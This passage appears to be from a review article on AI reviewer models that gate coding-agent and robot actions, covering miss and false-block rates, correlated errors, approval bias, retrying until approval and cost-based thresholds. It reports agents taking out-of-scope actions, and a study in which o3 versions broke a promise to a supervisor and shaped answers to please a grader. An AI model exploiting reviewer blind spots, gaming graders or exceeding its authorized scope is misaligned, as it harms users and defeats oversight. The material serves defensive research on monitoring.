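Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request. For the file example, it permitted the agent to delete only files in the test environment that belonged to Alex and to the auth project. It gave the conditions but didn't list the files. The same reviewers judged the same recorded actions again:

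| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Misses and false blocks both fell because the reviewers could now tell allowed actions from forbidden ones. Making a reviewer stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks.

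Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action separately from how risky it is. It rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorized under the original requests, but only six with the rule stated.

Once the reviewers had the rule, additional facts became useful. The table gives the combined miss rates under the common procedure.

| What the reviewer received | Original request | Rule stated |
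|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Current details of each object as well | 59% | 1% |

To judge whether an agent may cancel a job, a reviewer needs to know both the rule and who owns the job. The command contains only the job's identifier, and the owner's name may appear only in a list that the agent requested earlier. Models given the rule but not the list missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they had both. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see tool outputs, so one drawback is that it can't see such a list. A program could instead look up the owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

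The reviewer also approved some actions that it recognized the user hadn't authorized. In the second Codex run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the action was small, limited or reversible. Such approvals may be reasonable when the user's wishes are vague, but they're harder to defend when the user has said which files the agent may delete. If designers want such limits to be absolute, they could have a program block every action with a low authorization rating, whatever its risk.

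### How far the result goes

The added statements came from the same reference answers as the labels. They were complete and correct, and together with the original requests they reproduced the label for every object the researchers observed. The miss rates of 8% to 26% therefore measure how well reviewers apply a perfect rule. Real users will write rules with gaps and mistakes, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. Enforcing a rule this precise might not need a language model. If a program can look up a file's owner, project and environment, a few lines of code can enforce all three conditions. Deriving such a rule from what the user wrote is harder.

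Some separate evidence suggests that reviewers benefit from clearer rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on invented tool calls, using rules about general dangers such as permanently deleting data. Each rule was initially a one-sentence definition. Adding examples of what it did and didn't cover lowered every model's miss rate, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered false alarms for 21 of the models. One model, Jev 1.14, went from missing 10.7% of the dangers to 1.8%, and from interrupting 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%.

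The language models that wrote these examples hadn't seen the test cases, but they had seen the rulebook used to label them, so the same objection applies less strongly. Beno's company also makes a product of this kind. Still, the examples helped 22 of the 23 models on scenarios written after the first experiments. When Beno replaced the names of commands and files in the examples with general descriptions, the strongest models caught just as many dangers, which suggests they had learned where the boundary lay rather than just matching words.

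Yang and colleagues also reran all three agents on the 128 tasks from the beginning with the rules stated. In these 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished for other reasons.

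This may be the most useful result in the study, but it is little evidence in favour of reviewers. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, so the same proposals would have stayed in scope without a reviewer. The reviewers' only effect on scope was to block some authorized actions, about 6% in Claude Code, 1% in Codex and none in Qwen Code. Clear instructions helped the proposer directly, and on these tasks they did far more good than the review had.

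The 384 runs used only eight different scope statements, and the agents faced no attacker. A scope statement also has to clarify the right thing. Yang and colleagues contrast their result with *Intent Contracts* (2026), which clarified only which environment the user meant. There, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything still affected the wrong target.

### The same refund, allowed and forbidden

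A reviewer given the rule and the facts still has to apply the rule to the facts correctly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence about permission. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager withdraws it. Each of the 50 scenarios has two versions in which the action is permitted and two in which it is forbidden, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

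The reviewers received the policy, the request and the evidence. On the 160 versions that the researchers kept for testing, two reviewers made no mistakes: Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model that reasoned before answering, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. The other six did worse. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content and doesn't read a policy, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It also allowed every permitted action, but checking for harmful content does little to establish whether a particular employee may issue a refund.

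The researchers also used 1,215 requests from public examples of two access-control systems, whose own software determines the right answer. These are harder because permission may pass through several steps. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right. Its one wrong approval let a user open a folder because the user owned a document inside it. Safeguard got 84.2% right and rejected 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including one from a user who wanted to see an expense claim she had submitted herself.

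So a model that anyone can download can apply a written permission rule almost perfectly when it has the rule and the relevant facts. This supports the view that missing rules caused most of the errors on AmPermBench, although the tests differ in other ways. Jing and colleagues tested single decisions with all the evidence in one place, whereas a coding agent's reviewer may have to find the relevant sentence in a long session.

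The study also found a less visible version of the problem with Claude Opus 5.5's refusals. In one arrangement, the reviewer had to list the policy's requirements and its supporting evidence along with its decision. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, blocked all 80 forbidden actions in one run, but 58 of those blocks happened because the program couldn't read the answer. It also completed only 10 of the 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, the model completed 71 permitted actions and again let no forbidden action through, so the miss rate alone would not have shown any difference between the two runs.

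In the access-control test, Safeguard served as a second reviewer and checked every request that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. It rejected the one request that had been wrongly approved, but also 171 that were permitted.

### Why plainly dangerous commands are easier

Auto mode missed about half of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues, but it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test that most of the 1,053 human testers failed. The commands in that test were dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the reviewer could recognize them from its standing instructions and the commands alone. Whether an action is out of scope depends on what the user allowed, and the command may not show that. For example, a command that deletes Sam's old file may look the same as one that deletes Alex's.

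A reviewer can also catch a scope error when the request sets the limit. In one incident Anthropic reports, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports on real overeager actions seems to come from cases where the user had said something relevant but hadn't agreed to that particular action.

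A product's overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of bad actions it faces. If a share *w* of them are plainly dangerous and the rest are out of scope for reasons nobody stated, then

overall miss rate = *w* × *m*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *m*₂

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates for the two kinds. With auto mode's 11% and 54%, the overall rate would be about 15% if nine in ten bad actions were plainly dangerous, and about 33% if half were. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different versions and tests. AmPermBench is deliberately full of vague requests, and none of these studies measures how common such requests are in ordinary work.

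Some rules are stable enough to write down once. Claude Code lets an organization list the websites, storage and code repositories it trusts. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Administrators can also add "hard deny" rules, which the reviewer should enforce even if a user asks for the action. These settings can't record that Alex wants only Alex's own files deleted this afternoon. Stored permission can outlast its purpose. *Approval Laundering* (2026) notes that AmPermBench doesn't test whether an earlier approval still holds in a new session or for a different agent.

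When a limit applies only to one task, the agent or the reviewer could ask the user about it. One question about whose files to delete would have supplied an important part of the missing rule, and a user can answer it more easily than they can inspect a deletion command. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how often an agent would have to. If it asked before every loosely worded task, users might start answering without thinking, as many already do with permission prompts.

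## Do the two models miss the same mistakes?

A reviewer that overlooks one bad action in ten may stop nearly all of a proposer's mistakes or none of them, depending on which mistakes the proposer makes. Suppose the proposer picks a bad action in 5% of situations, and in 10% of situations the reviewer couldn't recognise a bad action if it saw one. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a bad action gets through in

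0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

of situations. If the proposer goes wrong only where the reviewer can't tell, every mistake gets through. That is 5% of situations, the same as with no reviewer.

Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the proposer's 5%, *m* is the reviewer's 10% and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets through is

*pm* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*))

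Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two models' failures raises the share of situations in which both fail from 0.5% to 1.8%. Both failures are rare, so they seldom coincide by chance, and even a weak common cause makes joint failures much more common. The reviewer would then miss 36% of this proposer's bad actions, although it fails in only 10% of situations overall. A miss rate measured on invented cases, or on another model's mistakes, can therefore be far too low.

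### People and auto mode on the same commands

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a person and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands, so the overlap between their misses can be measured. The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 commands (1,053 × 0.864 × 0.110). The table gives the actual counts, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

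| | Auto mode caught it | Auto mode missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 (127) | 6 (16) |
| Tester missed it | 800 (810) | 110 (100) |

Both missed 110 of the same commands, ten more than expected if their misses were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the misses are probably slightly related. Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers caught and 12% of those that testers approved, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous than others.

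The two checks' misses are only slightly correlated (about 0.09), and that correlation isn't the main reason that 110 commands got past both. Even if the misses had been fully independent, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the checks need to be reasonably good as well as different.

A person and a language model are very different reviewers. When one language model reviews actions proposed by another, the two have probably learned from much of the same text.

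### How often language models share an error

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
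|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This matters for a reviewer that works out its own answer and approves the proposer's if they match. Suppose the reviewer also gets 30% of the questions wrong that the proposer gets wrong. If it picked among the wrong options at random, as in the Helm baseline, its wrong answer would match the proposer's 33% of the time, so it would approve 0.30 × 33% = 10% of the proposer's mistakes. With the 60% agreement Kim and colleagues measured on Helm, it would approve 0.30 × 60% = 18%.

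When Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges in this way, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had got the question wrong itself.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company reduces shared mistakes, but not by much. After adjusting for the other factors measured, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

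Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key is mistaken, good models will tend to agree on an answer that is marked wrong even if they share no particular weakness.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

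*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would choose the same option 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, *κ* is 0.42, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a confident choice.

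The researchers had nine models judge written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a good judge and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

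Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If the trend has continued, today's models share more mistakes than the ones in these older studies. But both studies mainly used exam-style questions, so the same correlations may not hold when a model judges a shell command or a robot's movement.

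### A bias towards approval

A reviewer can also miss mistakes because it approves too readily. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They had vision-language models judge about 1,300 recorded runs of agents using websites or desktop programs. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart without sorting by price, and never checked out. The reviewer approved the run and wrote a justification.

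To fix this, the researchers propose splitting the review into two steps. The model first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the whole run and judges it using that description. If the task is to find the cheapest product, the description might include sorting by price, which would make the missing step easier to notice. The table shows how four of the models did with an ordinary prompt and with the two steps.

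| Reviewer | Failures approved, ordinary | Failures approved, two steps | Successes rejected, ordinary | Successes rejected, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

The two steps made the reviewers stricter, but this is only part of the explanation, because their overall accuracy also rose. GPT-5's approval rate for failed runs fell by nine percentage points, while its rejection rate for successful runs rose by only one. Some of those rejections were arguably right, because the scripts that labeled runs as successes or failures sometimes passed an agent that bought the first result and happened to get the cheapest one.

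Using a reviewer from another model family did not remove the bias. GPT-4.1 still approved more than a third of the failures by agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS, which are other companies' models. The bias was worse when the reviewer was weaker or the agent was stronger. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from one model hardly helped either, because those verdicts largely miss the same failures. Voting raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 48% on the websites and lowered it from 63% to 62% on the desktop.

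The two-step reviewer also raised agents' success rates more than the ordinary reviewer did. On the website tasks, an agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary reviewer and 54% with a two-step reviewer. On the desktop tasks, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The two-step reviewer wrongly objected in 7.4% of the website tasks, but the agent usually succeeded anyway, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure.

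Andrade and colleagues also tried both reviewers on a simulated robot that had to fit a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. The robot policy completed the task in 24% of attempts without a reviewer, 16% with the ordinary reviewer and 32% with the two-step one. Differences of eight points are hard to distinguish from chance without several hundred attempts, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the websites.

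Language models sometimes lean towards rejection rather than approval. When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected nearly all the correct ones, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning judged almost every steering action unsafe. Someone building a reviewer has to measure which way it leans on the task at hand.

### Reviewers that use different evidence

Two checks are less likely to fail together if they look at different things. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an early system built on this idea. Sentinel monitors a robot with a statistical check and a vision-language model at the same time, and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

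The statistical check, STAC, uses the fact that many robot policies plan further ahead than they act. A policy might plan 16 movements, carry out eight and then plan again, so the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. If the policy is working well, the plans should roughly agree. A single pair can differ by chance, for example if the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences over the run:

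*η* = Σ *D*(old plans, new plans)

Here *D* measures how far apart the two distributions are. STAC raises an alarm when *η* exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 95% of successful practice runs would stay below it.

Checking whether the robot's plans agree with each other catches a robot that dithers or jerks about, but not one that calmly puts the object in the wrong place, because that robot's plans are consistent. A vision-language model can catch this second failure because it watches a video of the run so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o takes 14 seconds on average to answer, which is slow, but a stalled robot rarely needs to be stopped within a second.

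In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by behaving erratically, STAC caught 99% of failures and GPT-4o caught 77%. Where it mostly failed by making no progress, STAC caught only 44%, but the two together caught 93%. Agia and colleagues report that the pair caught 18% more failures than either detector alone. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. They missed different failures, so together they caught all ten. With so few failures, two detectors with those rates would usually catch all ten even if their misses were independent.

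Joining two detectors in this way also joins their false alarms. On the erratic failures, STAC raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs and GPT-4o in 9%. If these were independent, at least one would occur in

1 − 0.94 × 0.91 = 14%

of successful runs, and the actual figure was 13%. Since STAC already caught nearly every failure of this kind, adding GPT-4o lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91%. The second detector was worth having only because the robot could also fail in ways that STAC couldn't detect.

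### Failure detectors since Sentinel

Later researchers have mostly tried to build a better single detector. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model with eight billion parameters on about 31,000 examples, roughly half of them failures. Robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers created more by altering successful runs. In simulation, for example, they stopped the gripper from closing. They couldn't do this with recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing.

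Guardian judges a plan before the robot starts, then judges each step by comparing pictures from before and after it. On three sets of real-world examples it had not trained on, Guardian was at least as accurate as GPT-4o in every test. Its accuracy at judging steps was 86%, 85%, and 77%, compared with 80%, 79%, and 77% for GPT-4o. The sets are small, and only the second result, from 357 examples, gives much reason to think Guardian's lead isn't due to chance. Sentinel's video prompt, used without STAC, made GPT-4o less accurate in four of the five tests, so the prompt alone doesn't explain how well Sentinel worked.

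A robot policy's own internal signals are another source of evidence. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a small network to read the numbers inside a vision-language-action model just before they become movements. As with HDH, the reviewer trained on a robot's past runs, the only labels were whether each run succeeded or failed. But HDH applies that label to every decision in the run, whereas Hide-and-Seek requires only that the most suspicious moment of a failed run score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one:

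max *s*ₜ (failed run) > max *s*ₜ (successful run) + margin

where *s*ₜ is the score at time *t*. A second rule finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. The detector was 13.1% more accurate than a vision-language monitor and over 2,000 times faster. Park and colleagues also tested STAC on one of their policies. The average of its detection rate and its rate of correctly leaving successful runs alone was about 67% on familiar tasks, compared with over 90% on one of the tasks in the Sentinel study. Detectors evidently don't keep their accuracy from one robot to another.

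These comparisons rank detectors by accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show which two to combine. A less accurate detector may be the better one to add if it catches what the first one misses. For example, a network that reads the policy's internal signals might detect nothing unusual when the policy confidently mistakes one object for another, while a separate model that uses the camera image might detect the mistake. Researchers would need to publish the two-by-two table of joint misses to show whether this happens.

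The thresholds in Sentinel and Hide-and-Seek both have a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only false alarms. Both papers set their thresholds using successful runs, which can't be used to estimate how many failures the detector will miss.

### Trying until the reviewer approves

Even when a reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the proposer, repeated attempts can find them. Let *p* be the share of the proposer's actions that are good, *f* the reviewer's false-block rate and *m* its miss rate. On each attempt, the possible outcomes are

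approved and good: *A* = *p*(1 − *f*)

approved and bad: *B* = (1 − *p*)*m*

rejected: *r* = 1 − *A* − *B*

Among actions approved at the first attempt, the share that are good is *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). Now suppose the proposer keeps trying until the reviewer approves something, with the same chances each time. The probability of ending with a good action is

*A* + *rA* + *r*²*A* + … = *A* ÷ (1 − *r*) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

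This is the same share as before. Trying again makes it more likely that the system ends up with an approved action, but no more likely that an approved action is good. For the invented reviewer with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate, the result depends heavily on the proposer:

| Good actions proposed | Approved at first attempt | Good actions among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 95% |
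| 50% | 58% | 83% |
| 10% | 28% | 35% |

In practice, the share falls with each attempt, because tasks differ in difficulty. The proposer soon gets an approved answer on the easy ones, so the later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where more of what it proposes is bad. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this with a simple model. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming problems, they estimate that 58% of the problems are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The reviewer approves every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These values give the following results:

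| Attempt | Problems that get an approved program | Correct programs among those |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 84% |
| Second | 15% | 58% |
| Third | 7% | 42% |

With unlimited attempts, every problem gets an approved program, but 28% of those programs are wrong, compared with 16% of those approved at the first attempt. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy is to stop after two attempts, or after one if it does twice as much harm. These limits hold even if computing time is free.

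The researchers found the same pattern with real programs. Their reviewer was a set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the results. They then used a much larger set of tests to find out which approved programs were correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the basic tests. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how often they tried, because too many of their approved programs were wrong.

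Stroebl and colleagues studied unit tests, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewer that sometimes approves bad work. Coding agents differ in that they are told why an action was blocked. They can use the reason to propose something better, or something equally bad that the reviewer doesn't recognise. The limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex restrict how long an agent can keep doing either.

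Candidate selection can have a similar effect without any retries. Suppose one in every 100 of a policy's proposals is a bad action that the reviewer mistakenly scores above everything else. With a single proposal, the robot executes such an action 1% of the time. With 16 candidates to choose from, at least one is of this kind

1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15%

of the time, and the reviewer always picks it. More candidates also give the reviewer more good actions to find, so selection can still help overall, as it did when *DiVeR*'s robot chose among 16. The danger is greatest when the reviewer's worst errors are overestimates.

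### Training the proposer to please a grader

Training can do the same thing on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and bad behaviour that the grader misses can earn a high score and become more common. The Road Runner agent used trial and error to find what the Blocker missed, whereas a language model can reason about who will judge its work and what they want.

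In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes language models pay more attention to the grader's preferences. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of the model answered 4.

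An example like this can't show how strong the tendency is, and a capable model may suspect that such a prompt is a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed instead. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second, the preferences are reversed. A model that cares only about what its developers want should be more honest after reading the first set, and one that cares about the grader should be more honest after the second.

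In the main honesty test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

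Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so the change is far too large to be due to chance. A similar change appeared in a test about falsifying reports. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks, even when users or developers supposedly wanted the opposite. Their preference between users and developers changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made them more obedient to everyone.

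To check the method, the researchers applied it to models that others had trained to cheat on tests for higher scores. On the coding-style test, the difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that it rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5. The researchers note that this matches the impression of Redwood Research, which trained both models, that the Kimi version had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

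Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model at work as a kind of grader. A proposer that aims to satisfy its reviewer isn't a problem where the reviewer judges well, and the late version of o3 was most honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward. But where the reviewer judges badly, the proposer has no reason to avoid the mistakes that the reviewer approves, so the reviewer misses a growing share of the mistakes that remain. In the opening example, the proposer's error rate might fall from 5% to 1% while the errors that get past the reviewer stay at 0.5% of all actions. The reviewer's miss rate would then have risen from 10% to 50%.

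The experiment doesn't show that this happens in any product. It used a single training run without the safety training a released model gets, and it had no separate reviewer whose misses the researchers could count. Engineers could test for this directly by collecting bad actions from early and late versions of a proposer and giving both sets to the reviewer it will work with. If the reviewer misses a larger share of the late ones, they could repeat the test with a second reviewer that played no part in training. If the second reviewer also misses a larger share of the late ones, that would suggest the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. An increase only for the first reviewer would suggest that the proposer has learned that reviewer's blind spots.

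## When do the benefits outweigh false blocks and delay?

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions that need review, and 10 of them are dangerous. With the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate from the March tests of Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer blocks 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 dangerous actions and 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks are mistaken.

With a base rate *π*, a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *f*, the share of blocks that are correct is

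*π*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Correct blocks | Harmless blocks per dangerous action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 48 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 0.5 |
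| 500 | 415 | 38 | 92% | 0.1 |

Most blocks are mistaken whenever fewer than about 48 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, but the reviewer may still be worth having. According to Anthropic, the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block. If a retry takes a minute, false blocks delay the agent by about five minutes for each dangerous action stopped when 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, and by 48 minutes when 1 in 10,000 is. Either delay is worth accepting to save a live database, but not to prevent a stray file.

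### Tests that contain too many attacks

Computer security faced the problem of false alarms long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that looks for break-ins, because break-ins are so rare.

Tests of newer detectors often hide how many alerts would be false when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the researchers' own detectors scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. That figure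 would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. They ran it with two models on two sets of recorded sessions.

| Model and test set | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct alerts if 2% are hijacked |
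|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the most reliable alerts on one test set and the least reliable on the other, although it caught nearly the same share of attacks in both. A false-block rate measured on someone else's test set is therefore a poor guide to one's own rate.

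The same kind of reviewer looks much better when rogue runs are common. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and flagged 5.6% of the others. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 10 in 10,000 runs were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### A blocking threshold from costs

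Let *q* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless action and *M* the cost of allowing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, allowing the action has an expected cost of *qM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*. The rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The system should therefore block when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to

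*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Some invented costs show how far this threshold can move:

| Cost of a false block | Harm if the action goes ahead | Block if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A retry, 1 minute | A bad edit, 1 minute to undo | 50% |
| A retry, 1 minute | Deleted build files, 10 minutes to recreate | 9% |
| A retry, 1 minute | A lost database, 40 hours of work | 0.04% |
| The agent stops overnight, 6 hours lost | A lost database, 40 hours of work | 13% |

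The reviewer needs strong evidence to block an action that is easy to undo, but only a slight suspicion to block an irreversible one, unless a false block would also do serious harm.

The rule requires an accurate probability that the action is dangerous, and a reviewer's score often isn't one. Suppose the scores are accurate on a test set where half the actions are dangerous, and one action scores 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous in ordinary work, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 10 ÷ 9,990, or a probability of about 0.9%. At that probability, the rule would justify protecting the database but not the build files.

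An edit is also reversible only if someone notices the mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested ways for an agent to specify an edit to a file. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently corrupted a file, because they failed visibly when the text didn't match. If 10% of bad edits went unnoticed and each of those eventually wasted 40 hours, the average harm would rise from 1 minute to 241, and the threshold in the first row would fall from 50% to 0.4%.

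A reviewer can warn instead of blocking. Althoubi also built a program that checks shell commands in about 2.6 milliseconds. It blocks a command if the syntax is invalid or the named program doesn't exist. These two checks are exact, so they never stopped a valid command, and they caught half of the invalid ones. The program also looks up each option in the tool's help text, which may be incomplete, so an unknown option only triggers a warning. Together, the checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands and gave false warnings on 7% of valid ones. A warning is less disruptive than a block, so it makes sense at a lower probability of harm. The checks don't test whether a valid command is a good idea.

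### A yes-or-no check before each step

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, built a language-model check with an adjustable threshold. Their system automates recurring desktop tasks, such as filing expense reports. It turns an agent's run into a reusable program that uses fixed code for the stable parts and calls models for things like finding a button. The program can go wrong if the screen isn't in the expected state, such as when a cookie banner covers a form and absorbs a click.

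Before each step that changes something on the computer, a vision-language model receives the task, the code for the step, an explanation of it, the current state of the screen and a list of completed steps. It answers with a single token, "yes" if the step should run now and "no" otherwise. The system then compares the probabilities of the two answers:

*p*ₙₒ = *P*(no) ÷ [*P*(yes) + *P*(no)]

The check blocks the step if *p*ₙₒ is at least *θ*. If "no" has a probability of 60% and "yes" 20%, *p*ₙₒ is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The researchers tested the check with *θ* = 0.78, so this step would run even though "no" was the more likely answer.

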